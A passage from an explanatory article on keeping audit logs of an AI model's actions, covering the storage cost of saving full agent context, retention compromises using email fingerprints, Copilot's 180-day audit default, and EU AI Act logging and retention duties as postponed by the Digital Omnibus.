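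The cost depends partly on how the company stores the text. An agent sends its whole context to the model at each step, so a log that saves every input in full saves the same emails repeatedly. If each of n steps adds k kilobytes, the log grows to

k · n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes, compared with k · n if the software saves each piece once and refers to it afterwards. For a task with 20 steps, saving everything in full takes 10.5 times as much space.

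A reasonable compromise is to keep the short entries for a long time and the full text, under stricter access, for a few months. The short entries can include a fingerprint of each email. If the email is still in Priya's mailbox a year later, an investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the one the assistant read. But if she has deleted it, nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint.

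According to *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot's audit log, Microsoft's premium audit service keeps records from its mail and file services for one year but records of Copilot interactions for only 180 days, unless the customer sets a longer period. A company that discovered the theft after eight months would still have the record of the sent mail but might have lost the record of what Copilot had read.

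### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Priya's assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it handles deliveries, but it could if her company used it to sort job applications.

Three provisions matter most. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks the system poses and substantial changes to it, and help the provider and the company using the system monitor it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the company using the system. Both must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection,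 provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

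Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, so a provider could comply without recording every prompt or tool argument. The minimum retention period is six calendar months, or 181 to 184 days. A company that used Copilot in a high-risk system and relied on the 180-day default would therefore delete its logs one to four days too early.
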